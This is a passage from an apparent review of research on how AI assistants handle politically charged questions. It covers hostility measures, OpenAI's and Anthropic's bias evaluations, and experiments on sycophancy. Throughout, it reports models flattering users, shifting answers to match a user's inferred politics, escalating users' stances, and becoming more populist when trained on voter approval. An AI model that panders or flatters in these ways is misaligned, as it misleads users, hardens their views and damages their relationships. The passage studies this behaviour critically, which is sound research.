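Early tests of hostility in models' writing avoided most of these problems by not asking questions. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) had 77 language models write sentences beginning with "We are" or "They are". They collected 2,000 sentences per model and used a classifier to label each positive, neutral or negative. They counted it as out-group hostility if "They are" sentences were negative more often than "We are" sentences.

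Across the 56 models that simply continued "We are" or "They are", the odds of a negative sentence were 115% higher after "They are", and the odds of a positive one were 93% higher after "We are". The paper describes the sentences as "more likely" to be negative or positive, but a given percentage increase in odds is a smaller percentage increase in probability. If 20% of "We are" sentences were negative, 115% higher odds would make about 35% of "They are" sentences negative, an increase of 75%.

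Most of those 56 models were base models, which had learned to predict text but had no further training as assistants. Hu and colleagues tested models with further training by asking for a sentence after a random line of web text, and these models generally showed smaller differences.

Training data could also increase the hostility. Hu and colleagues trained several older models further on tweets by American partisans. The odds of a negative sentence had been 83% higher after "They are", and the extra training raised that figure to 550%. One small model trained on Republican tweets wrote, "They are the evil Democrats who have failed America." When the team removed the positive in-group sentences and the negative out-group sentences from the tweets, the same model was about as biased as before the extra training, or less.

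A negative sentence isn't necessarily hostile, and "they" doesn't necessarily refer to an out-group. A model's apology beginning "We are also sorry for all the inconvenience" counted as negative, and "They are out of stock" could too. Hu and colleagues say they didn't intend their method to classify single sentences. It can show a general tendency in a model's writing but can't identify a harmful answer.

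In a later test of newer models, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025, *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs*) collected 297,600 responses from ten Chinese models and scored them for toxicity as well as sentiment. They point out that negative text can be harmless, as when it criticizes a policy, and that a condescending stereotype can be harmful even if its sentiment is positive. Training models to follow instructions often reduced the sentiment gap between "we" and "they" responses, but the toxicity gap was more persistent. Many of the sentiment gaps were small, with odds 0% to 20% higher.

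Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2025), in *Us-vs-Them bias in Large Language Models*, asked models including GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 to write sentences, then had GPT-4.1 score each one from 0 to 100 for bias. This score comes closer to measuring animosity than sentiment does, but it was applied to sentences written on request. None of these studies applied AAPA or the moral-emotional word list to an assistant's answers to ordinary questions.

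### Choosing a baseline

An assistant has no chronological feed to compare its answers with, so the auditor has to choose another baseline, and each choice tests something different.

The auditor could also word the question neutrally, as in "Why do many Republican voters support cutting food aid?" The topic and the out-group stay the same, so a difference between the answers shows how the assistant responds to the user's hostility. But an assistant that insults Republicans however the question is worded would show no difference. Writing a neutral question also takes judgment, since some Republicans would object to "cutting" and prefer "reforming".

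Researchers can ask the same question from the other side, as a Republican might: "Why do Democratic voters hate working people?" Comparing the two answers can reveal whether an assistant treats one party's voters worse than the other's. It can't detect an assistant that warmly agrees with everyone, because the two answers would be equally hostile. Some of the difference may also come from the topic, since a question about food aid has no exact mirror image.

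An auditor can compare two assistants' answers to the same questions to see which assistant is more hostile. This helps someone choosing between them. But the less hostile one could still be hostile, and the comparison will change whenever either company updates its model.

**A human reply.** This baseline shows whether people get a more hostile answer from an assistant than they would from another person, but the result depends on which people the auditor picks. Hu and colleagues' data show how much this matters:

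| Who wrote the sentences | Increase in odds of a negative sentence after "They are" |
|---|---|
| Models in real conversations | 57% |
| People, in web text used to train models | 70% |
| Users in the same real conversations | 158% |

*From Hu and colleagues.*

The models look slightly better than people on the web and much better than their own users, but neither group is an obvious stand-in for the friend or colleague someone might otherwise have asked.

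Recent human text may also be partly written by assistants. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) compares the hostility and toxicity of online comments before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and separates replies written with a language model's help from the rest. If such help makes comments less hostile, as the title suggests, human replies collected today would be a less hostile baseline than those from 2021, and an assistant would look worse by comparison.

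To test whether an assistant inflames users, auditors should start with neutrally worded questions, so that any hostility in the answer comes from the assistant and not the prompt. They should also ask the mirrored question, with the groups swapped, to check for uneven treatment. They should report the raw scores as well, because the difference between the two scores would hide hostility that is equal toward both groups.

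### Charged wording against neutral wording

To calculate the effect of charged wording, the auditor writes *n* pairs of questions and collects several answers to each version, since an assistant can answer the same question differently each time. The auditor then averages the scores for each version and takes the difference:

$$\text{change} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\bar{s}_{i,\text{charged}} - \bar{s}_{i,\text{neutral}}\right)$$

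Here $\bar{s}_{i,\text{charged}}$ is the average score of the answers to the charged version of question *i*, and $\bar{s}_{i,\text{neutral}}$ is the average for the neutral version. A positive result means that answers to charged wording are more hostile on average.

Take an invented audit in which a grader scores out-group animosity from 0 (none) to 4 (intense), with five answers to each version:

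| Topic | Charged | Neutral | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food aid | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| The border | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Gun laws | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Schools | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| **Average** | **1.25** | **0.45** | **0.80** |

Charged wording raises the score by 0.8 points, but with only four topics, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 1.3. If the topics differ, collecting fifty answers per question instead of five wouldn't narrow the interval much, so the auditor needs more topics.

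The result can be misleading if the score is a poor measure. If the auditor counted moral-emotional words, an assistant could get a positive change just by writing "Republicans don't hate poor people" in reply to the charged version, because "hate" would count. If the auditor counted out-group mentions, an assistant that switched from a balanced answer to one that agreed with the user would get a negative change, because it would replace "Republicans" with "they".

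Refusals also distort the comparison. If an assistant declines to answer half of the charged questions, those refusals will probably score zero for hostility and lower the average, even if the remaining answers are very hostile. The auditor should therefore report the refusal rate separately. Liu, Li and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions often refused to complete short prompts or asked for clarification. To get usable responses, the researchers added a neutral sentence of context, drawn from the same set for "we" and "they" prompts so that the context wouldn't favor either.

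Prama and colleagues' 2025 data allow a real comparison of this kind, although they changed the model's instructions instead of the question. They had models write "They are" sentences first with no political identity and then as a liberal or a conservative. These are the average hostility scores:

| Model | No identity | Liberal | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 45.2 | 68.6 | 87.2 |
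| DeepSeek-3.1 | 60.5 | 69.7 | 76.8 |
| Grok 3 | 60.4 | 73.4 | 82.3 |
| Llama 3.1 | 63.6 | 91.4 | 94.7 |

*From Prama and colleagues, on a scale from 0 to 100.*

GPT-4.1 had the lowest score when it wrote without an identity, but its score rose by 42 points when it wrote as a conservative, the largest increase in the table. DeepSeek-3.1's score started higher but rose by only 16 points. Which of the two models looks better therefore depends on whether an audit reports only the starting score or only the increase.

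The scores are rough. GPT-4.1 scored the sentences, including its own, and its scores differed from human ones by 12.6 points on average. This error would cancel out of the increases if it were the same for every sentence, but not if it affected only partisan ones. Telling a model to write as a partisan also pushes it much harder than asking it a loaded question, so the increases don't show what an ordinary angry user would get.

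The choice of neutral version can also affect the findings. In *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) looked for the connections inside four older models that produced bias. They wrote 660 prompts about groups of people and changed each in two ways. One change replaced the group's name with a meaningless placeholder such as "abc", and the other kept the name but swapped "we" for "they". The two changes pointed to different connections. Auditors of answers should similarly try more than one neutral wording, and be wary of a result that depends on which one they use.

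### Training a model to win votes

If a company trains a model to please an audience, the model may learn that attacking opponents works and give hostile answers even when the question isn't hostile. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested this with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model wrote pairs of campaign statements based on the biographies of real congressional candidates. Twenty simulated voters, played by another language model, said which statement in each pair they preferred and why. El and Zou then trained the models on the winning statements and, in one version, also on the voters' reasons.

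They used GPT-4o to check the statements for populist rhetoric and disinformation before and after training. With the voters' reasons included, these were the results:

| | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Contests won against the untrained model | 53.0% | 54.9% |
| Populist statements, before and after | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Statements with disinformation, before and after | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |

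*From El and Zou.*

The paper's abstract makes the tradeoff look simpler than it was by combining results from two models trained by different methods. The 4.9% gain in vote share comes from Llama, while the 12.5% increase in populism and 22.3% increase in disinformation come from Qwen. The increases are also relative. Llama's vote gain came with an 8.5% rise in populism, which is about two more populist statements per hundred.

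The result for populism is fairly robust. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated voters defined by age, sex, education, income and where they lived, instead of by short biographies. Populism rose by 14% to 25% for both models under both training methods. Disinformation did not increase on average with these voters, so the evidence that competition for votes makes models less truthful is much weaker. El and Zou also found that real people preferred a trained model's sales pitches, but they did not test campaign statements this way.

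Populism is broader than out-group animosity, since a politician can attack "the elites" without attacking the other party's voters. In El and Zou's example, though, the two are nearly the same. Before training, the model called a candidate a "powerful defender of our Constitution" without saying who threatened the Constitution. After training, it wrote about "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution". A grader looking for out-group hostility should notice that change easily.

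An assistant's answer is written for one person, who has often already named the group they oppose. Training on that person's approval could encourage sycophancy, the tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user. El and Zou didn't test this. But if an assistant learned to please angry users, it could give more answers like the one that agreed with the user about food aid, and that increase would barely change word counts or AAPA scores.

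## Rubrics written for assistants: escalation, invalidation and accommodation

The measures for posts did not detect the problem with the invented answer that agreed with a Democrat about food aid, because the problem was how the answer treated the question. In late 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a test that scores answers in relation to what the user asked. Both companies designed their tests to measure political fairness rather than whether answers inflame people, but one part of OpenAI's test comes close to measuring the latter.

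### Five wordings and five behaviors

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a set of about 500 questions on 100 topics, drawn from the main American parties' platforms and from cultural issues such as parenting. Each topic has five wordings: a neutral one, a mildly slanted one from each side, and an emotionally charged one from each side. The neutral question about the border covers its role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The charged liberal version contains the phrase "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative version begins "Our country is being invaded, and we're losing control."

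An LLM grader, GPT-5 thinking, evaluates the assistant's answer to each question. For each of five behaviors, it lists the problems it finds and assigns a score, then it scores the whole answer from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased). OpenAI's researchers also created a reference answer to each question and used these answers to check the grader while they refined its instructions.

Here are the five behaviors, with invented replies to the question "Why do Republican voters hate poor people? They're cheering the food aid cuts."

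| Behavior | What the grader penalizes | Invented reply |
|---|---|---|
| User invalidation | Dismissing the user's view in political terms, beyond disagreeing about facts | "Progressives always get worked up about these 'cuts'." |
| User escalation | Mirroring and strengthening the political stance in the question | "They do, and it's worse than you think." |
| Personal political expression | Presenting a political opinion as the assistant's own | "I think cutting food aid is wrong." |
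| Asymmetric coverage | Giving one side when several views are legitimate and the user didn't ask for just one | Three paragraphs on hungry children, and nothing on why anyone supports the cuts |
| Political refusal | Declining to engage with a political question without a good reason | "I can't discuss political parties." |

The agreeing answer about food aid should do badly here. It escalates by going from "You're right" to "There's no reasoning with people like that", which the user hadn't claimed. It also leaves out every reason a Republican might give. The grader is shown the question, which identifies who "they" are.

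User escalation comes closest to inflaming the user because it is the only one of the five that involves pushing people further in the direction they already lean. If someone arrives angry at Republicans, an escalating answer gives them a stronger version of their own view. But the definition covers political stances, which needn't be hostile to anyone. An assistant that answers "Shouldn't we tax inheritance more?" with "Yes, and at twice the rate you're thinking of" has escalated without insulting anyone. If it instead answers a neutral question about welfare by sneering at Republicans, the user had no stance to escalate, and the sneer would have to count as personal expression or one-sided coverage. To detect inflammatory answers, an auditor would need to score escalation and out-group animosity separately and look for answers that are high on both.

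User invalidation might make people more hostile in a different way. OpenAI gives the example of an answer that puts the user's own phrase in scare quotes. A conservative who asks about family values and gets the phrase back in quotation marks may conclude that the assistant sides with people who look down on conservatives, and like those people a little less. This is a guess about readers, and scoring the text alone can't confirm it. But it is a reason to track escalation and invalidation together, since an assistant that has learned never to echo charged language could start lecturing people instead. OpenAI reports that its GPT-5 models improved on all five behaviors, so reducing escalation apparently didn't increase invalidation.

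### Mirroring a tone without strengthening a stance

OpenAI allows the model to mirror a user's tone as long as the model's "reasoning, coverage, and factual grounding" stay neutral. That is easy when the tone has nothing to do with the politics, such as when a user writes in slang and the model replies in slang.

Anger at a group is harder to separate from the user's stance, because it makes up most of that stance. If a user writes that the country is being invaded and the assistant replies "That's infuriating", it matches the user's tone but also agrees that there is something to be furious about. "You sound furious" acknowledges the feeling without sharing it, though some users would find it patronizing, and a strict grader might mark it as invalidation. The published version of the grader's instructions is simplified and omits the criteria for each behavior, so outsiders can't tell which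 replies OpenAI meant to penalize.

Researchers could test whether a grader mistakes sympathy for escalation by writing several replies to the same angry question and varying their warmth and political stance separately. If the escalation score rises with warmth while the stance stays the same, the grader is penalizing sympathy.

### What the scores hide

Among OpenAI's older models, o3 had an overall bias score of 0.138 and GPT-4o had 0.107. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Even the reference answers didn't score zero, so a small part of each score may reflect the grader's strictness. All the models did well on neutral and mildly slanted questions and showed moderate bias on charged ones. Charged liberal questions produced the most bias. Biased answers mostly involved personal opinions, one-sided coverage or escalation, while invalidation and refusals were rare.

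Quite different assistants could have the same average of 0.107. One might score about 0.107 on every answer, while another might score 0.05 on nine answers in ten and 0.62 on the tenth, so that one user in ten gets a thoroughly slanted answer. For anyone worried about inflammatory answers, the average escalation score on charged questions alone would be more useful.

OpenAI also applied its method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic, and estimated that less than 0.01% of all responses showed any signs of political bias. The denominator includes recipes, homework and computer code. OpenAI itself attributes the low figure partly to how rarely people ask politically slanted questions. The rate among political answers depends on how many of those there are:

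$$\text{biased share of political answers} = \frac{\text{biased share of all answers}}{\text{political share of all answers}}$$

If 1% of responses are political, then 0.01% of all responses is 1% of the political ones. If 0.1% of responses are replies to charged political questions, that same 0.01% could be as much as 10% of those replies. Out of a billion responses, 0.01% is 100,000.

A rate this low could consist entirely of false alarms, as with rare posts that call for violence, because wrongly flagging one harmless answer in 10,000 would be enough to produce it. OpenAI's post doesn't give the grader's sensitivity or specificity, or the score at which an answer counts as showing "signs" of bias.

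### Equal treatment of both sides

A month later, Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compared how a model handles two requests that take opposite sides, such as one about Democrats' healthcare policies and one about Republicans', rather than judging whether each answer is objective. The 1,350 pairs cover 150 topics and include requests for persuasive essays, jokes and analyses of the evidence.

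Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers on three criteria. The main one is even-handedness, or whether both requests get help of similar depth, with similarly strong evidence. The other two are whether the answers acknowledge opposing perspectives and whether the model refuses. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest for even-handedness (97%), followed by Grok 4 (96%), Claude Opus 4.1 (95%), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (94%), GPT-5 (89%) and Llama 4 (66%). The scores aren't fully comparable, because the Claude models ran with the instructions Anthropic gives them on its own site, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any. Anthropic says such instructions can make an appreciable difference.

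Like any comparison of mirrored questions, the even-handedness score can miss an assistant that inflames both sides equally. An assistant asked to argue for each party's healthcare policy might write one essay calling Republicans murderers and another calling Democrats murderers, equally long and well sourced. The opposing-perspectives score might detect this, since tirades seldom acknowledge the other side. But many of the requests are for one-sided persuasion, so an assistant that leaves out the other side is often just following instructions. Even the best model on this criterion, Opus 4.1, acknowledged opposing views in only 46% of its answers.

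Anthropic kept using the test in 2026. TokenFeed reports even-handedness scores of 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6, and the table of contents of a 2026 Anthropic system card includes a section on political bias and even-handedness. Scores this close to the maximum make it hard to distinguish between models.

In July 2026 the *Washington Post* tested whether chatbots gave balanced answers on controversial political matters. *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (Hindi, 2026) reports that many had clear leanings. ChatGPT most often presented left-leaning arguments, while Gemini offered arguments from both sides.

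### Graders that agree with each other

Both companies used their own models as graders, and each grader scored its own answers. A model that fails to detect a slant when writing an answer may also miss it when grading. Crude favoritism seems unlikely in Anthropic's case, since Claude ranked two competitors above itself.

Anthropic also had other models regrade some of the answers. On even-handedness, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 92% of the time and with Claude Opus 4.1 94% of the time. Human graders in a similar test agreed 85% of the time, so Anthropic concludes that models are more consistent than people.

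These percentages overstate how well the graders agree, because most pairs pass and chance agreement is therefore high. If each grader passed nine pairs in ten, close to the six models' average score, 92% agreement would correspond to a kappa of about 0.56, and 85% to only 0.17. The human graders worked on a different set, where chance agreement may have been lower, but if they barely agreed beyond chance on which pairs are even-handed, their grades are a weak standard for checking a model.

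Results can also depend on which company's model does the grading. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the GPT-5 and Claude graders disagreed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer said only that the issue was complex and people disagreed, while Claude failed such pairs. Llama's low score therefore depends partly on Claude's stricter reading of the instructions. Claude's reading seems better, since giving one side an essay and the other a platitude is unequal treatment.

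Models can agree with each other without being accurate. In an independent audit, *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to score the political positions in assistants' answers. The two models' scores had a correlation of 0.92 with each other, but 0.74 with a human coder's scores on a subsample of 700 classifications. The main findings held when Timoneda repeated the analysis with each model alone to check for favoritism.

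Both companies' tests are mostly about American politics, and OpenAI's main results are for American English. OpenAI says early results suggest that the same kinds of bias appear in other regions, but that doesn't mean they are equally common there. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, had models vote on 48 Swiss referendums in the country's four national languages. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in every language 98% of the time, and a Mistral model only 50%. The models agreed most with left-wing parties on a standard Swiss questionnaire, but with centrist parties on the referendums. An escalation score from American questions may be similarly hard to apply to Switzerland.

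### When the asker has politics

OpenAI varied the wording of the question and Anthropic varied which side the request favored, but neither varied what the assistant knew about the user. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) varied that knowledge in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*. They put multiple-choice political questions to six models, in some cases adding a sentence such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question," and collected 30,990 responses.

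Many of the questions came from Pew Research Center surveys, so the researchers could compare each model's answers with those of real Democrats and Republicans. They used the 500 questions on which the two parties differed most:

| Who the asker claims to be | Share of questions on which the model is closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| Nobody in particular | 70–77% |
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
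| A conservative Republican | 14–43% |

*Ranges across six models, from Törnberg and Schimmel.*

The models moved eight times as far for the Republican as for the Democrat on the main measure, which compares whole distributions of answers. This is partly because they had less room to move left. They may also have already treated the anonymous asker as someone on the left. When asked who was probably asking, they named a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of responses. On the 30 most partisan questions, they responded 75% of the time that this person wanted the answer Democrats prefer. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) similarly found that ChatGPT's default answers most resembled those it gave to left-leaning users.

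This seems to contradict OpenAI, which found that charged *liberal* questions have the strongest pull. Both results can be right, because Törnberg and Schimmel measured how far answers moved from the model's starting point, while OpenAI measured how far they ended up from neutral. In the table, the answers to the Republican moved much further than the answers to the progressive, but they ended up 7 to 36 points from an even split, compared with 35 to 43 for the progressive.

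A stated label is an artificial cue, since few people mention their party before asking a question. Timoneda instead had users reveal their politics in conversation, using 7,500 scripted exchanges with six systems. The topics were abortion, Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism and, as a harmless control, pineapple on pizza. Over seven messages, the user greeted the assistant, explained why the topic was on their mind and gradually stated their views. The user then asked, for example, "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer.

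The systems behaved very differently on abortion. GPT-5.5 took a position in 93% of its answers, averaging 8.40 with strongly liberal users and 4.82 with strongly conservative ones on a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). Gemma, an open model from Google, never took a position in 900 answers. Claude took one in 35% of its answers to strong conservatives and about 3% of those to everyone else. Grok rarely answered, and when it did, it averaged near 0 with strong conservatives and about 4 with strong liberals.

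GPT-5.5 readily took sides in Timoneda's test, even though OpenAI's rubric penalizes personal political opinions. The GPT-5 models' low scores on single questions evidently don't guarantee that a later model will show restraint when a user presses for an answer. Timoneda reached GPT-5.5 through OpenAI's developer interface, so ChatGPT may behave somewhat differently. Refusals also aren't comparable between the two tests, because Timoneda counts an answer as a refusal if it lays out both sides without choosing one, which is often what OpenAI wants.

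The replies before the abortion question are the most relevant to escalation. In an exploratory analysis, Timoneda scored how the systems responded to each of the user's four statements of their views. With DeepSeek, each step in the user's views on the five-step range from strongly conservative to strongly liberal shifted the first reply by 0.35 points and the fourth by 1.08. Mistral's replies shifted in almost the same way. A test that stops after one answer would measure only the first, smaller shift.

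Five of the six systems kept the same position on climate change and Nazism whatever the user believed. Grok accommodated climate skeptics the most. All six accommodated the user's opinion on pizza, so a system that stays neutral on abortion can still agree with users on other topics.

### Simulated partisans and real conversations

Scripted users say the same thing whatever the assistant replies. Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026), in *AI Pandering*, had a language model play the user instead, so that it could argue back. They gave it five political identities, from the populist right to the anti-establishment left, and three tones: confrontational, curious and sympathetic. It talked to ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, elections and vaccines without stating its ideology. They measured pandering in three ways.

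The researchers compared which news outlets the chatbots recommended to each persona. Both chatbots tended to send conservatives to conservative outlets and liberals to liberal ones, but Grok recommended Fox News to a wider range of personas.

**Agreement.** In *AI Pandering*, a simulated user tried to persuade the chatbot, and ended the conversation with one codeword if it thought it had succeeded and another if it thought it never would. The paper reports that the chatbots moved toward the user's initial view in 60–90% of conversations. The researchers also calculated how similar the user's and chatbot's messages were in meaning.

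**Confidence in facts.** After each conversation, the researchers asked the chatbot how confident it was in established facts, such as the security of the 2020 election. They also asked open questions, such as whether many illegal immigrants had voted in that election. ChatGPT gave a clear "no" to over 85% of centrist and liberal personas but only 60–70% of those on the far right. Answers about vaccines and the climate barely changed.

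The differences in confidence are the most convincing of these results because the question was identical each time. The agreement measures are weaker. The codeword depends on a simulated user's opinion of its own persuasiveness. Confrontational personas also declared success less often than sympathetic ones at every point on the political spectrum, even though Bisbee and colleagues report that pandering was strongest with the confrontational ones. Similarity in meaning is a flawed measure because a chatbot that rebuts every point in a message will use much of the same language as one that endorses it.

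Bisbee and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper limit, because simulated partisans express their politics more clearly and consistently than most people do. So they also looked for pandering in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with older versions of ChatGPT. They listed 60 pairs of terms that conservatives and liberals use for the same thing, such as "illegal immigrant" and "undocumented worker". They scored the user's and the chatbot's wording in 7,674 political conversations from −1 (all liberal terms) to 1 (all conservative terms), leaving out conversations in which the user had asked for a particular perspective.

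The chatbot's score rose by 0.32 points for each point the user's score rose. This held when the researchers compared only conversations on the same topic, and the figure was 0.42 when they compared different conversations by the same person. So the chatbot picks up its users' vocabulary outside the laboratory. But this word count ignores negation too, so an answer that says "There is no evidence of widespread voter fraud" counts as adopting conservative language if the user said "voter fraud" first.

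### The claim that chatbots moderate people

In March 2026 John Burn-Murdoch of the *Financial Times* published an analysis that appears to point the other way. It used data from the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey. MediaCat's *Will AI calm us all down a bit?* summarizes the analysis as showing that social media elevates fringe views while AI systems often nudge users back toward the political center.

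No real users took part, according to a critique by James Rosen-Birch in UnHerd (2026). Burn-Murdoch had language models play the users, and gave half of them opinions based on the survey. They discussed political subjects with the main chatbots. He then calculated each user's new opinion as a weighted average:

$$\text{new opinion} = 0.8 \times \text{user's opinion} + 0.2 \times \text{chatbot's position}$$

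The analysis therefore measured what chatbots say to simulated users, but assumed how much the answers would sway people. Burn-Murdoch cited a study in *Science* to support the weights, but Rosen-Birch objects that the study tested chatbots instructed to persuade people and doesn't justify a 20% shift for everyone.

With this formula, a user moves toward the center whenever the chatbot's position is more moderate than their own, and a user already at the end of the scale can't move any further out. If a strongly conservative user starts at 0 on the abortion scale and a strongly liberal one at 10, GPT-5.5's average answers in Timoneda's figures (4.82 and 8.40) would move them to about 0.96 and 9.68. The gap between them would shrink from 10 points to 8.7, even though GPT-5.5 tailored its answers to each user's politics.

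An assistant can therefore accommodate its users and still be more moderate than they are, so the *Financial Times* analysis and the audits don't necessarily conflict. Under the formula, a chatbot would push people apart only if its answers were more extreme than its users' own views, which is roughly what OpenAI means by escalation. The result concerns ideological polarization, not affective polarization.

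### Agreement with a user and hostility to others

The audits of accommodation also don't measure hostility toward people who disagree. On Timoneda's scale, "Abortion should be illegal in all cases" scores 0, and it still scores 0 with "and the people who defend it are murderers" added. Törnberg and Schimmel's models picked options from a list, so their answers couldn't include insults.

Whether accommodation involves hostility depends on what the user is saying. A chatbot that agrees abortion should be legal is endorsing an ordinary political opinion. The personas in *AI Pandering* held angrier views. One believed that people who dismiss concerns about crime as "racist" are trying to silence critics, and another believed that portraying immigrants as criminals comes from "racialized fear". Both views accuse the other side of bad motives, so a chatbot that endorses them is doing more than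 agreeing about policy.

Bisbee and colleagues also found that, for every combination of ideology and tone, chatbots explicitly or implicitly encouraged some kind of action in at least 66% of conversations. *AI Pandering* calls this pattern "especially troubling", but the action can be harmless, such as checking a voter registration.

The researchers published all their conversation logs online, so someone else could score them for hostility. A grader would separately rate each of the persona's messages and each of the chatbot's replies for out-group animosity. If the replies are consistently milder than the messages, the chatbots are accommodating partisans without inflaming them. If the replies are harsher, or attack people the persona hadn't mentioned, the chatbots are escalating the hostility.

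## Whether conversations with assistants change hostility

Graders can identify answers that escalate, but they can't show whether those answers make readers more hostile, so researchers test that with experiments like those on feeds. Participants fill in a survey before and after talking for a few minutes to a randomly assigned chatbot.

How to interpret a difference in hostility depends on what the researchers told the chatbot to do. Some researchers test an assistant as deployed, with only its maker's instructions. Many instead tell it to flatter the user, argue with them or pose as a Republican. An experiment that tells a chatbot to flatter people can show how flattery affects them, but not how often assistants flatter users without being told to.

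Researchers also need a comparison group that has no conversation or chats about something harmless. Suppose people who talk to a flattering chatbot end up 6 points colder toward someone than people who talk to a critical one. Without the comparison group, researchers can't tell whether the flattery made people colder or the criticism made them warmer.

### Flattery and firmer opinions

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, describes the groups. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with the model given no special instructions, a second with the model told to validate their views,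 and a third with the model told to question their views and suggest alternatives. A control group talked about owning cats and dogs. Everyone rated their support for gun control, and their certainty, before and after the conversation. The second experiment repeated this with GPT-5 on abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that a chatbot that researchers told to be sycophantic made opinions more extreme by 2.68 percentage points and raised certainty by 4.04. A disagreeable chatbot lowered extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control group. The chatbot without special instructions, which was closest to ordinary use, didn't significantly increase extremity, although the researchers had predicted that it would.

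People consistently preferred the sycophantic chatbots to the disagreeable ones. They also considered the sycophantic ones unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. A company that relies on users to report biased answers would therefore hear mostly about answers that contradicted the users.

The last experiment separated two things a sycophantic chatbot does, which are praising the user's view and supplying facts that support it. Some chatbots gave facts and others only validated or disagreed. When the chatbots gave facts, the sycophantic one left people with more extreme opinions than the disagreeable one. Iyer reports no such difference between the chatbots that gave no facts. Validation instead affected how much people enjoyed the conversation. A grader that looks for flattery could therefore miss the supporting facts that moved people's opinions. OpenAI's "asymmetric coverage"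 score comes closer to capturing them.

None of this establishes an effect on affective polarization. The outcomes in the paper's abstract are extremity, certainty, preference for a chatbot, enjoyment, perceived bias, and self-ratings on traits such as intelligence and empathy. They don't include a rating of the other side, and Iyer and Hedrih don't mention one either. Someone who becomes surer that the country needs stricter gun laws may or may not think worse of gun owners.

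### A quarrel with one person

The strongest evidence that an assistant's agreement can damage relationships comes from private life. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 deployed models endorse what users do. They used 3,027 requests for advice, 6,560 statements describing harmful acts such as forging a supervisor's signature, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's voters had judged the poster to be in the wrong in all 2,000 posts.

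On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, which is apparently a difference in percentage points. On the Reddit posts, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases and humans in 0%, and a relative increase from zero can't be calculated. The paper's figures for the three collections (48, 51 and 47) also average about 49. The human figure for Reddit is zero because of how the researchers chose the posts, so the Reddit result shows how often models contradict a clear human verdict rather than how they compare with people on a typical quarrel.

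The rates also leave out replies that took no explicit side, and the median model took a side on only 885 of the 3,027 advice questions. The human baseline for these questions is also demanding. According to the team's preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), it came from top-voted Reddit replies and professional advice columnists, who may criticize the person asking more readily than a friend would.

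Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person Reddit voters had blamed for a quarrel, and read one reply that either endorsed or criticized what they had done. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight rounds with either a sycophantic or a critical chatbot. Those who talked to the sycophantic one rated themselves about 1 point more "in the right" on a 7-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologize, take the initiative or change their behavior. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those with sycophantic replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest.

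For the live conversations, the researchers customized one chatbot to be sycophantic and another to be critical. The sycophantic one endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do, so it is closer to what people use than a chatbot built to flatter as much as possible. The comparison is the weak point because the other chatbot disapproved of the user's actions and no group went without a chatbot. Some or all of the half-point difference could therefore come from criticism making people readier to apologize. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral baseline, and explain that participants often took neutral replies as approval.

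A feeling thermometer about political parties would not detect this effect, because a woman who decides not to apologize to her sister has no reason to rate Republicans differently. A thermometer about the sister might not detect it either, since people can rate someone 90 out of 100 and still refuse to apologize to them. Researchers who want to detect this kind of harm have to ask about the particular person and about what the user intends to do.

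Sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's perspective, which an auditor could check in the replies without surveying anyone. A count of mentions would therefore tend to *fall* as advice became more one-sided, as it did in the invented answers about food aid.

Party thermometers would also miss slower changes in how people feel about interacting with others in general. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) includes a study in which people completed 12 sessions over three weeks. The effect in its title concerns anyone a person might talk to instead of a chatbot, including friends and family, rather than an opposing group specifically.

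### Chatbots that speak for the other side

Three teams measured people's feelings about those with opposing views, and each found a way to improve those feelings. The researchers had instructed their chatbots to represent another person's politics or to argue, so the chatbots behaved very differently from a sycophantic assistant.

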